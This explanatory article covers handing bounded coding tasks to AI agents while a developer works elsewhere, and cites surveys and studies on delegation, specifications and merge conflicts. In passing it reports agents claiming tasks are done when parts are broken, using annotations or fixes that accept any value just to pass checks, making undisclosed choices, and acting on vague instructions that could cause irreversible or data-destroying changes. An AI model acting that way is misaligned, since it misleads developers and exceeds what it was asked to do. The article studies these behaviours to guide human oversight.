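# Handing Coding Tasks to AI Agents While Working on Something Else, and Checking the Results

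## What is parallel delegation to a coding agent?

In parallel delegation, a developer gives one or more bounded tasks to AI coding agents, works on another part of the program while the agents run, and then reviews the results. A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, using tools to read and edit files and run commands, and reacting to the results. Delegating a task is worthwhile only if writing the instructions and checking the result take the developer less effort than doing the task.

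The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot. With a chatbot, the person copies the suggested code into the project, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat. An agent's software does these steps itself. In *Why coding agents fail to boost productivity?*, Tkachev, a head of product at the programming-tools company JetBrains, divides the agent into a model and a harness. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness, an ordinary program such as Claude Code, gathers the relevant files and instructions, carries out any tool call in the model's output, and feeds the result back to the model. If the output is a request to run the tests and two of them fail, the failure messages become part of the model's next input, and the next output is probably an edit to the code. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call. A session is one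 continuous run of the loop, with its own instructions and history.

### An example: billing, types and three endpoints

Suppose a small company sells software by subscription, and one of its developers is rebuilding the Python code that bills customers. The developer writes by hand the rules for what a customer owes when, say, they move to a more expensive plan on the 12th of the month.

Two other jobs are waiting. The first, which goes to Agent A, is to add type annotations to an existing module that has none. The module is a file of related code that looks up customers and their plans. A type annotation states what kind of value belongs in a given place. For example, `seats: int` means that the number of seats must be a whole number. A separate program called a type checker can then search for places where the code supplies the wrong kind of value.

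Agent B gets three endpoints. An endpoint is an address at which a program accepts one kind of request over a network. The company needs one endpoint to create an invoice, one to fetch a single invoice, and one to list all of a customer's invoices. When a customer opens a page of past invoices, the browser sends a request to the third endpoint and receives the list in reply. Agent B only has to scaffold the endpoints, which means setting up the address, the check on incoming data, and the format of the reply for each, and leaving a placeholder where the developer's billing logic will go.

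All of this work belongs to one repository, which holds the project's files and the record of every past change to them. Each of the three workers has a branch, a separate line of changes. A branch doesn't affect the main version until someone merges it, which means adding its changes to the main version.

### One task from start to finish

The developer first gives Agent A a specification, or written instructions. Agent A must annotate every function in the customer module without changing what any function does or editing any other file. The task is finished when the type checker reports no errors and the test suite passes. A test suite is a set of small programs that run the project's code on known inputs and check the results against the expected ones.

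The developer then starts the session, in a terminal window or on a web page, and goes back to the billing rules. Meanwhile, with nobody watching, the agent reads the module, annotates some functions, runs the type checker, and edits again in response to the errors.

Twenty minutes in, the agent stops to ask about a function that returns a customer record when it finds a match and nothing when it doesn't. It asks whether the annotation should allow for both results or the function should raise an error when there is no match. Raising an error would change what the program does, so the developer replies in one line that the annotation should allow for both. An agent may also pick an answer and carry on, leaving the developer to discover the choice during review. Agents can get stuck without asking anything, too. The engineer and writer Osmani (2026), in *Your AI coding agents need a manager*,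 suggests a standing instruction to stop and report the obstacle after 15 minutes without significant progress.

The developer receives the finished work as a diff, a list of the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. The diff is usually part of a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it goes into the shared code. According to Osmani, GitHub's Copilot coding agent opens a draft pull request, works in the background, and then requests a review. The developer can leave comments, and the agent revises the code in response.

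Agent A's diff is mostly what the developer wanted, but two of the type annotations accept any value. They pass the type checker but give later readers no useful information, so the developer sends the diff back with a comment. If the whole diff had been poor, the developer could have deleted the branch, losing only the time and the computing charge, and then rewritten the specification or done the job by hand. The second version is fine, and the developer merges it. After that, other code may come to depend on it, which makes a mistake harder to undo.

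### Autocomplete, watched sessions and sessions left to run

Developers use AI in other ways that require different kinds of attention. With autocomplete, the tool proposes the next few words or lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores each proposal immediately. In a watched session, the agent writes the code while the developer follows along, interrupts and redirects it. In a session left to run, the developer reads little or nothing until the agent has a question or a result.

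*Survey Questions* from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, divides AI use slightly differently, into code completion, chat, a collaborative mode for broad changes, and an agent mode in which the AI operates in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight". Whether a developer is delegating in parallel depends on where their attention is, and the same software can be used either way. For example, a Claude Code session in a terminal becomes parallel delegation when the developer stops watching it and switches to other work.

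Osmani runs both kinds side by side. He uses local sessions, which he steers as they run, for architecture, ambiguous requirements and tricky restructuring. He sends bounded jobs such as test generation, documentation updates and small bug fixes to the background.

### How the practice took hold

Three coding agents designed to work unattended launched in 2025: OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, Google's Jules, and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Each runs on the company's servers, so a developer can start a task, close the laptop and come back to a proposed change.

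The best-known account of taking up the habit is by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, describes having been sceptical for an obvious reason: somebody has to review AI-generated code, he could barely keep up with one agent, and more agents would only leave him further behind. Within a few weeks he was running several anyway. He had found four kinds of work that added little to his mental load:

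- research, such as a trial program to find out whether two libraries work together, whose code he does not plan to keep
- questions about how an existing system works
- small maintenance, such as clearing a warning about an outdated function
- real changes that he has already specified in detail

This is consistent with his original objection, because he picked tasks that are easy to review and still reviewed and merged only one significant change at a time. Research and questions leave little or no code to merge, maintenance changes are small, and a change built to his own specification is quicker to check because he has already decided what it should do and how.

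Willison also had to decide how much freedom to give unattended agents, since an agent that needs approval for each command can't make progress while its owner is busy. He turned approvals off for local sessions where he was confident that no malicious instructions could reach the model. He sent riskier jobs to Codex Cloud, where the worst outcome he foresaw was a leak of his source code. Most of that code was already public, so a leak would matter less to him than to a company with private code.

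Other programmers had mixed experiences that autumn. In *New trend*, the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz said he had heard of success with parallel agents only from senior engineers. This was an impression from his contacts, and he gave no count. He guessed that people who already review several colleagues' work have the right habits for using parallel agents. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told him that he had cut back because he could mentally review only so much.

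The programmer Geoffrey Litt, whose post appears in Willison, *16 posts tagged “parallel-agents”*, compared himself to a surgeon, who does the central work while a team handles preparation and secondary tasks. This comparison fits the billing example better than the more common one between a developer and a manager, because Litt still writes the important code. He handed off jobs such as fixing type errors and writing documentation, sometimes for agents to do over lunch or overnight.

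Software makers followed quickly. Version 2.0 of the code editor Cursor came out on 29 October 2025, with an interface for running agents in parallel. Two weeks later Willison was running six agents in separate terminal windows, each applying the same upgrade to a different repository. This was about the easiest case, because agents in separate repositories cannot overwrite one another's files. By February 2026 he had lost track of an entire feature among his branches and copies, and recovered it from an agent's session logs.

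An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March 2026. They are useful partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, about a million tokens (word fragments) at most by Willison's account, and often gives better results below 200,000. A subagent can do a long search in its own session and return only the findings to the main agent. In one example from the Codex documentation, one subagent reproduces a fault in the browser, another traces the code responsible and a third writes the fix.

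A developer who delegates to an agent with three subagents is still delegating one task, with one specification and one result to review. Running three separate sessions means the developer has to divide the work, answer three sets of questions and read three diffs. Agents A and B are separate sessions. If agent B started a subagent for each endpoint, the developer might hardly notice.

By late 2026 the main tools supported local sessions, cloud sessions and subagents, and their makers were competing over how to manage them. GitHub had previewed Agent HQ, a control panel for agents from several companies. It can give the same task to several agents so that the developer can compare their outputs. In *AI Coding Agents* (2026), JetBrains lists Claude Agent, Codex and GitHub Copilot as options in its editors, and offers a preview of Air, an environment for combining several agents in one workflow.

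### How common it is

JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Claude Code led with 39%, up from 18% in January, followed by GitHub Copilot at 21% and Codex at 16%. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (JetBrains, 2026), which uses the same survey, reports that respondents attributed about 47% of the previous month's code entirely to agents, about 27% entirely to themselves, and 38% to people working with some AI help. These averages add up to 112% because they are rough self-estimates. Only about 22% of developers put the agents' share above 80%.

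The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveys a broader group and gets lower figures. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), which drew on more than 30,000 responses, reports that 66% of AI users work with coding agents. Of those who use coding assistants or agents, 73% do so daily.

None of these numbers measures what the developer was doing while the agent ran. The nearest evidence is a smaller poll of 1,100 people in April 2026, reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). In it, 69% of respondents described their workflow as using a single agent, 17% used several specialised agents, and 16% used several overlapping or coordinated ones. So roughly a third had a multi-agent arrangement, but that figure could overstate or understate parallel delegation. A developer who writes billing logic while one agent adds types would count as a single-agent user,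 and someone whose one agent starts subagents might count as a multi-agent user without ever supervising two tasks. The same poll found that 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, though a developer can leave a session alone for half an hour and still review everything it produces.

Studies of heavier users can't show how common parallel delegation is among developers in general. Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026), a vendor-commissioned survey of people already using agents, reports a median of five agents per team, not per person. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 developers at one research organisation who were recruited for their experience with parallel sessions. Most of them ran three sessions at a time. Running several agents at once was most likely still a minority habit in spring 2026. Nobody seems to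 have counted how many developers work alongside a single background agent.

### Why the two tasks look safe to hand over

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of some 14,300 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, the most common answer to a question about trust. Only 7% trusted it for many tasks including important decisions.

By that standard, the developer has divided the work sensibly. Python normally ignores type annotations when a program runs, so adding them should not change the module's behaviour, and a type checker can check them in seconds. The endpoints follow a pattern that already appears a dozen times in the repository. The developer can send each one a sample request and check the reply, and no customer will use them until the billing logic exists. The billing logic has no existing pattern to copy, a mistake in it would take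 the wrong amount from someone's account, and the developer is still working out some of the rules while writing the code.

Still, a result that seems easy to verify can pass its checks and be wrong. A type checker can show that the annotations are consistent with one another and with the code it analyzes, but not that they match the data the company holds. An endpoint can also return a correctly formatted invoice to a customer who has no right to see it.

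## Which tasks can be handed over, and what must the instructions say?

A task suits an unattended agent when it meets four conditions:

- It has a clear end.
- It depends on little that is still changing.
- Checking the result costs less than doing the work.
- The developer can undo a mistake.

Nobody seems to have tested these conditions as a set, but there is some evidence for each of them.

### The four conditions

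A clear end is a state of the code that anyone can recognise, such as "every function has annotations and the type checker reports no errors". "Tidy up the customer module" doesn't describe such a state, so the developer could only rely on the agent to say when it had finished. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use agents, and 41% said agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

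Developers can assign GitHub's Copilot agent an issue, which is a written description of a bug or a wanted change. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) compared issues on 32 criteria. Project maintainers merged the agent's work more often when the issue was well scoped, self-contained and specific about the implementation, and less often when the issue relied on outside configuration, dependencies or interfaces to other programs. These are correlations, and people who write careful issues may also pick easier tasks.

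Dependencies cause the most trouble when they are still changing. Agent B works from a copy of the project made when its session began. If the developer changes an invoice from a single total to a list of charges in the meantime, agent B will deliver three endpoints that return the old format.

Developers often choose not to delegate because of the effort of checking the result. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers said they work without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. About half also keep tasks that they want to understand deeply or learn from, and 55% found large or multi-file changes hard to review. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) advises maintainers to give agents narrow tasks, because merge rates fall as changes grow.

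A mistake is easy to undo while the work is only text on an unmerged branch, but harder to undo once a change reaches something outside the repository. Infrastructure code, for example, describes the servers and databases that a program runs on, and applying it creates or removes the real ones. According to *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), roughly a quarter of agents' migrations and removals in such code could destroy resources that hold data. Restoring the old file would not bring the data back. For the same reason, agent B should not touch the database table that stores real invoices.

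By these standards, the type annotations can be handed over, and so can the endpoints once the developer has decided what an invoice contains. The billing rules can't be handed over yet because that task has no clear end.

Developers largely agree that agents are suitable for simple and tedious tasks. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 33 survey responses described agents as suitable for simple tasks and one described them as unsuitable. For tedious tasks, 26 described them as suitable and none as unsuitable. Beyond that, developers differ. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence people give agents in 11 activities, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Evidently, one developer may leave an agent unattended on the same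 kind of task that another would watch closely.

### Why the developer usually keeps the blocking task

Some projects have a task that all the others depend on. In the billing project, that task is defining an invoice record: which fields it has, whether the amount is one number or several, and how it refers to a customer. The endpoints return that record, and the billing rules fill it in.

If the developer gave this job to an agent, they would have little to work on in the meantime. The session might take five minutes or forty, stop halfway with a question, or produce work that needs a second attempt, and any delay would hold up the rest of the project. The developer could start on the billing rules, but would have to guess what the agent would decide. So the developer writes the record by hand, merges it, and then starts agent B.

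Blocking tasks also tend to contain decisions that shape the work that follows. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed what four early adopters, including Willison and Ronacher, wrote about their work in 2025. All four settled the purpose, limits and success criteria before delegating anything, and made the architectural decisions themselves.

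One exception is a library upgrade that breaks forty files in the same way, so that nothing runs until somebody repairs them. An agent will probably do that faster than a person, but the developer has to wait for the result anyway, so it makes sense to watch the session.

### Which kinds of work maintainers accept

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known early figures in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They collected 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025, in 157 open-source projects, and matched them with 567 that the same people made without it. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code requests and 91.0% of the others. Of the merged requests, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code went in without further changes, against 58.5% of the others. About 46% of all the Claude Code requests were therefore merged as first submitted.

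Later studies distinguish between kinds of work. Several use AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,156 of these pull requests, from five agents. Each had received at least one review or comment from someone other than its creator.

| Kind of work | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Chores, such as updating version numbers | 84.0% |
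| Documentation | 82.1% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

In the running example, adding types is closest to refactoring, and scaffolding endpoints is a small new feature that follows a pattern. The rates roughly follow the four conditions. Documentation rarely breaks anything, while a performance improvement is hard to confirm without careful measurement. Pinna and colleagues suggest that the documentation rate may instead reflect less strict reviewing.

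*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with documentation, build configuration and other maintenance ahead of features and fixes. But the choice of agent can matter as much as the kind of task. For bug fixes, Pinna and colleagues found merge rates from 45.6% for Devin to 83.0% for Codex, a wider gap than between chores and performance work. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which excludes Codex, reports that maintainers rejected 46% of 3,225 fixes by four other agents.

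The AIDev requests behind the table date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they come from much weaker agents than those of late 2026. The ranking may have changed less than the percentages, but that is a guess.

### Why a merge is weak evidence

A merge shows that somebody accepted a change, but not that the change was correct or that anyone looked at it closely. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 AIDev pull requests by hand. In 79.1% of the merged ones, they found no visible round of feedback and correction. Some of those changes were no doubt fine already, and others may have been accepted after only a glance. In another 15.4%, a reviewer had asked for revisions or fixed the code directly, so the merged result was partly a person's work.

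Performance fixes allow a more direct test, because a researcher can measure whether the program got faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes written by agents. Maintainers had accepted all 30, but 18 delivered the improvement and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so passing them did not show that the fix worked. The sample is small, and performance is an unusually hard category.

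Problems can also surface after the merge. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-quality scanner over 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that being merged was not a reliable sign of quality. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) examined about 110,000 pull requests and found that agent-written code changed more over time than human-written code. This doesn't prove that the agents' code was worse, because much of their work was in little-known repositories, which may change faster anyway.

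Rejections are hard to interpret too. Peralta and colleagues could attribute only 35.7% of them to a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons, such as a duplicate or abandoned request, and the rest had no discernible reason.

Developers give agents the work they expect agents to do well, which also pushes the merge rate up. Among the merged pull requests that Watanabe and colleagues classified, 18.8% of those made with Claude Code involved tests, against 4.5% of the others, and refactoring and documentation were also more common. The merge rates of 83.8% and 91.0% therefore cover different mixtures of work. If the agents had the easier share, the gap on equal tasks would be wider than seven points. Sorting by kind of task, as in the table, removes only part of the problem, because a developer still chooses which refactoring to hand over. The figures also leave out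 failures that occur when a developer runs an agent locally, since the developer can delete a bad result without opening a pull request.

### How simple tasks hide decisions

Adding types can require design decisions, even though it looks mechanical. Suppose the customer module has a function, `add_seats`, that takes a customer and a number of seats. The company's website calls it with the number 12. An old import script calls it with the text "12", copied from a spreadsheet, and this works because the function converts whatever it receives into a number. If the annotation allows only whole numbers, the import script's call violates it. If it also allows text, every future caller may pass text too. The existing code is consistent with both annotations, so somebody has to decide what the function *should* accept.

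The endpoints require more decisions, such as whether everyone at a customer's company may read its invoices or only the account's owner. If a stranger asks for invoice 5012, a reply of "forbidden" confirms that the invoice exists, whereas "not found" does not. The website may display error messages only when they arrive in a particular format. A customer with 4,000 invoices needs the list in pages, which programmers call pagination. If the newest invoices come first and page two means "skip the first 50", an invoice created while someone is reading page one will push the last item on that page onto page two, so the reader sees it twice. An agent can make all these choices without mentioning them, and they cause some of the faults in its work.

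No reasonable set of instructions could settle every detail in advance, and even specialists leave gaps. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) whose developers wrote the instructions from scratch and reviewed them. In 29 of its 113 tasks, the instructions omitted at least one requirement that most of the otherwise successful models then missed. In two of these tasks, every attempt examined had passed the official tests. The instructions had two sensible readings, and the reference solution happened to follow one of them.

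### Whether agents ask or guess

Leaving requirements out of the instructions can ruin the result. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000, and withheld some of the client's requirements. They ran two models under three conditions and counted a task as a success only if the finished software passed every acceptance test.

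| Model | No contact with the client | Questions first | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The client was another AI model with access to the full requirements, and the agents had to finish their questions before writing any code. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, reached 67% after asking. These jobs were far larger than the three endpoints in the billing example, so the numbers don't carry over, but a developer can still have the agent read the relevant files and list its questions, spend five minutes answering them, and then turn to other work. Asking recovered only part of the benefit of having the full requirements, so it is better for the developer to write down whatever they already know.

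Li and colleagues told their agents to ask clarifying questions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when an instruction is vague, using 69 kinds of operational task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, kept the surrounding system the same, and let the agents act without approval. Across five combinations of model and harness, the share of runs in which the agent asked a clarifying question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%.

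Vagueness about the target caused the most mistakes. When the instruction named the exact object, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of cases. When it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%. Agents did ask more often as the target became vaguer, but the possible harm barely affected whether they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would be contained and 64.0% where it could spread and be irreversible. The models were fairly small, and newer agents may be more careful, but a developer still shouldn't count on an agent to notice a danger that the instructions don't mention.

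How often a model asks also depends on its harness, the software it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex software and 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted agents to pause and ask when instructions are ambiguous, and 65% wanted them to pause before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. About half said they step in when an agent changes more than they asked for.

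### Weak and strong specifications for the two tasks

A useful specification lists the files in scope, a pattern to copy, the forbidden changes, the conditions for accepting the result, and when the agent should stop and ask. Deciding what counts as success is still mostly a human job. Of the 171 agent users in the survey by Ververs and colleagues, 83% said a person should mainly or entirely decide what a task must achieve, and 73% said the same about what counts as evidence that the result works, but 78% would leave mechanical refactoring and cleanup mainly or entirely to the agent.

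A weak specification for agent A might be one line:

> Add type annotations to the customer module.

A strong one would be closer to this:

> Add type annotations to every function in `customers.py`. Edit no other file. Follow the style of `plans.py`, which already has annotations. Do not rename anything or change what any function does. Do not use annotations that accept any value, and do not switch off the type checker for any line. The task is finished when the type checker reports no errors in `customers.py` and the full test suite passes. If callers pass different kinds of value to the same function, or a correct annotation would require a change in behaviour, stop. List the callers and ask me which is intended.

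Agent A's original instructions lacked the ban on annotations that accept any value. The ban would have prevented the two such annotations in its first diff. The stopping rule covers cases like `add_seats`, where only the developer knows what the function should accept.

For agent B, the weak version is again the obvious one:

> Scaffold endpoints to create an invoice, fetch an invoice and list a customer's invoices.

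The strong version has to settle more:

> Add the three invoice endpoints in `api/invoices.py` and their tests in `tests/test_invoices.py`. Edit no other file. Copy the structure of `api/subscriptions.py`, including its login check, error format and pagination. List invoices newest first, 50 to a page. Only our billing staff may create invoices. They may read any invoice, and an account's owner may read that account's invoices. For anyone else, reply "not found", as if the invoice did not exist. Use the invoice record in `billing/models.py` as it is. To get an amount, call `calculate_invoice`, which I am still writing. In the tests, replace it with a fixed amount. Do not write billing rules, change the database, add libraries or contact any live service. The task is finished when the full test suite passes and the new tests cover a valid request, a badly formed request and a request from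 someone without permission for each endpoint. If the invoice record lacks a field you need, or `subscriptions.py` has no example to follow, stop and ask.

Pointing agent B to `subscriptions.py` gives it dozens of small decisions that the company has already made, so the developer doesn't have to remember them all. The agent will also copy any mistakes in that file, so the developer should choose a pattern worth repeating. The ban on database changes and live services makes clear which actions are dangerous, and naming `calculate_invoice` marks the boundary between agent B's work and the developer's.

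Writing these instructions takes time, perhaps ten minutes for the endpoints, but much of the text can be reused for the next module or set of endpoints. If the instructions become longer than the code they describe, the developer should probably just write the code.

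## How is work done at the same time kept from colliding?

Separate workspaces stop agents from interfering with one another while they run, but they don't make the finished changes fit together, so the developer also has to plan which tasks can run at the same time and check the combined code.

### Separate files, machines and data

Each worker already has a branch, but a folder on disk can hold only one branch at a time. If agents A and B both ran in the developer's project folder, agent B could switch the folder to its own branch while agent A was halfway through an edit. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), agents that share a folder tend to overwrite files that others are editing, and tests tend to fail for reasons unrelated to the task.

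A worktree solves this by giving each branch its own folder. The command `git worktree add -b types ../types` creates one for agent A. *Glite ARF* (2026) describes a researcher who ran up to twelve sessions at once on a single Mac, each in its own worktree.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, says worktrees still share the repository's history and its link to the remote copy. If the developer tells Claude Code to stop asking permission to run a certain command in agent A's worktree, the approval also covers agent B's worktree on most systems, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

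Programs in different worktrees also run on the same computer. Agent B's tests might need to start a web server on port 8000, a numbered channel for network traffic. If the developer's own copy of the program already uses that port, agent B's server can't start. Worse, its tests may send their requests to the developer's copy and test the wrong code. Temporary files cause similar trouble. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which two subagents each deleted and recreated the folder `/tmp/t1`, and one of them carried on with the other's test data. In another run, a subagent replaced the computer's copy of Git.

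A container prevents these clashes by giving a program its own files, installed software and ports on the same computer. A cloud session usually does the same on a company's servers. But agents in separate containers or cloud sessions can still connect to the same database over the network, and if agent A's test run empties the customer table, agent B's tests will fail. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, recommends separate test data, ports and credentials, and separate databases where practical. If a resource has to be shared, only one worker at a time should change it, and everyone should be able to see whose turn it is.

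Credentials and network rules limit what an agent can reach. Agent B needs permission to upload its own branch, but not to merge into the main version, and it doesn't need the key to the live payment service. Its network access might be limited to the sites that host the repository and the project's libraries. These limits also reduce the damage if an unattended agent does something unintended. Agents still share whatever the rules allow them all to reach, so two agents can use up the same daily allowance on an outside service.

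### One task per session

Instructions for two tasks can mix even when their files are separate. A developer might ask for the type annotations, move on to the endpoints in the same session, and then return to the types. The model's input now contains the requirements and history of both tasks.

*Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured how switching between unfinished tasks affects an agent, using 200 tasks built from the development histories of 19 Python projects. The agent received each task in stages, much as a request is followed by reviewers' comments. In one condition, it received all the stages of a task in a row. In the other, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same project between stages. Each task had its own copy of the files, so changes could not clash on disk.

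Across seven combinations of model and harness, switching reduced the share of tasks solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points (range 6.0 to 15.0). Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5% to 38.0%. In the logs, agents lost track of which requirements belonged to which task. One agent planned to gather changes from several tasks when it was time to submit only one. Another added a later extension but left an earlier requirement unfinished.

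Chang and colleagues then wrote an add-on that selected the history relevant to the current task and kept short notes on its progress. The add-on raised the share of interrupted tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved from 31.5% to 47.0%, about the same as its share without interruptions. A developer can get much the same separation by starting a new session for each task. The experiment tested mixing tasks, not pausing them, so it gives no reason to avoid pausing agent A's session overnight.

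Separate sessions still read the same standing instructions, such as the project's `CLAUDE.md` file in Claude Code. A bad rule in that file affects every session.

### Textual and semantic conflicts

A textual conflict occurs when two branches change the same lines, or when one edits a file that the other deletes. Git can't resolve the conflict automatically, so it stops the merge and marks where somebody has to choose which version to keep.

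To estimate how often simultaneous work collides, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, took pairs of agent pull requests that had been open at the same time in the same repository and tried to merge them with each other. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the 601 pairs from the same coding agent and 41.7% of the 115 pairs from different agents. Of the conflicts, 15.1% arose because both branches had created the same new file with different contents.

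Larger changes also conflict more often. In *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) tested 107,026 agent pull requests against the main version and found conflicts in 27.67%. The rate was about 10% for changes of around two lines and nearly 30% for changes of around 25 lines. They included only unmerged requests, so the overall rate for agents' work is probably lower.

A semantic conflict is harder to notice because Git merges the two branches without warning. Suppose the developer has merged agent A's annotations, including one that gives a customer's tax number the type "string or null" (text or no value, which Python writes as `None`). The developer now asks agent A to tighten any type that is looser than the code needs. Every customer in the test data is a business with a tax number, so agent A narrows the type to "string".

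Agent B started before this change. Its endpoint for fetching an invoice also returns the customer's details, in a format defined in `customers.py`. Private customers have no tax number, so the endpoint returns null for that field, and Agent B wrote a test for this case.

| Version of the code | Type of the tax number | Endpoint can return null | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's branch | string | no | pass |
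| Agent B's branch | string or null | yes | pass |
| Both merged | string | yes | fail |

The two agents edited different files, so the merge succeeds. The type checker then reports that the endpoint supplies null where the format requires a string. If the company's web framework also checks replies against their declared types, as some do, a private customer who opens an invoice will get an error page.

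The developer knows that private customers exist, so the right way to repair the merged program is to restore the old type. Agent A could instead make the endpoint return an empty string, and the checks would pass. Hall advises finding out what each change was meant to protect before choosing a fix, because agents that simply reconcile each other's diffs often produce a third version that nobody intended.

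This conflict was fairly easy to catch. Xu and colleagues call it a build conflict, meaning one that a compiler or similar tool can detect. They use "semantic" only for contradictions that those tools miss. In a semantic conflict, the developer's `calculate_invoice` might return an amount in cents while agent B's endpoint treats it as dollars. Both are whole numbers, so the type checker reports no error. Agent B's tests use a fixed amount in place of the real function, as the specification required, so they still pass after the merge. A $49 invoice then appears as $4,900. To catch this, the developer needs at least one test that sends a request through the real endpoint to the real billing function.

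### Planning by dependencies

*Claim Plane* (2026) makes the point that worktrees and branches don't show whether two planned changes are compatible. It proposes that each worker declare its intended changes before writing any code, so that a program can detect incompatible plans. A developer with two agents can do this with a short list:

| Task | Files it changes | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
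| Define the invoice record | `billing/models.py` | nothing unfinished |
| Tighten the types | `customers.py` | nothing unfinished |
| Scaffold the endpoints | `api/invoices.py`, `tests/test_invoices.py` | the invoice record, the customer details, `calculate_invoice` |
| Write the billing rules | `billing/rules.py` | the invoice record |

The last column shows that these tasks aren't independent, even though no file appears twice in the middle column. The endpoints rely on the customer details, which the types task may change, and on a billing function that doesn't exist yet. These are interfaces, the points where one part of a program depends on another. Hall considers them a more important source of collisions than files.

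The developer can also use the list to order the work. The invoice record still comes first. The developer then settles what `calculate_invoice` takes and returns, including the unit of money, before anyone builds on it. After that, work on the endpoints and the billing rules can proceed at the same time. Tightening the types should either finish before agent B starts or wait until the endpoints are in. It can also run alongside the other two tasks if the developer tells the agent doing it to leave the customer details alone.

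Tasks that change the same file are usually better done in sequence. A course by Anthropic recommends giving them to a single session, one after another. Of the 14 experienced users whom Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 divided their work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output, two ran parallel sessions only on separate projects, and one accepted overlaps and resolved the conflicts afterwards. One developer found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have.

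When the work is ready, the developer merges one branch, brings the new main version into the next branch, and reruns all the checks there before merging it. In the example, the developer merges the narrowed type first. The failure then appears on agent B's branch while the main version still works, and the developer can tell which change caused it. If the developer merged five branches at once and then ran the tests, a failure could come from any one of them or any combination.

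Tests that passed before the latest merge don't show that the merged code works. Only one task should update generated files and lists of library versions, because two tasks can each regenerate them from different starting points.

### Experiments on dividing the work among agents

Results were worst when agents had to coordinate as equals. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks, each consisting of two features for the same program. Each agent built one feature in its own container and could message the other agent. With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both features worked after merging in about 25% of cases, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

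Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use. The benchmark deliberately uses overlapping features, so its results show what happens when someone divides work badly and leaves the agents to coordinate.

Dividing the work went better with a manager. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents a system called CAID, in which a manager agent maps the dependencies between tasks and assigns those whose prerequisites are complete. Other agents, called engineers, work in separate worktrees and test their own changes. The manager merges each finished change, and if there is a conflict, the engineer that made the change has to repair it.

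On a benchmark for writing Python libraries from skeleton code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.1% alone and 59.1% with four engineer agents. On another, for reproducing research papers in code, its score rose from 57.2% alone to 63.3% with two. The weakest model on the second benchmark improved the most, from 10.5% to 36.1%. But on the library tasks, the Claude team took more than twice as long as the single agent and cost about four times as much.

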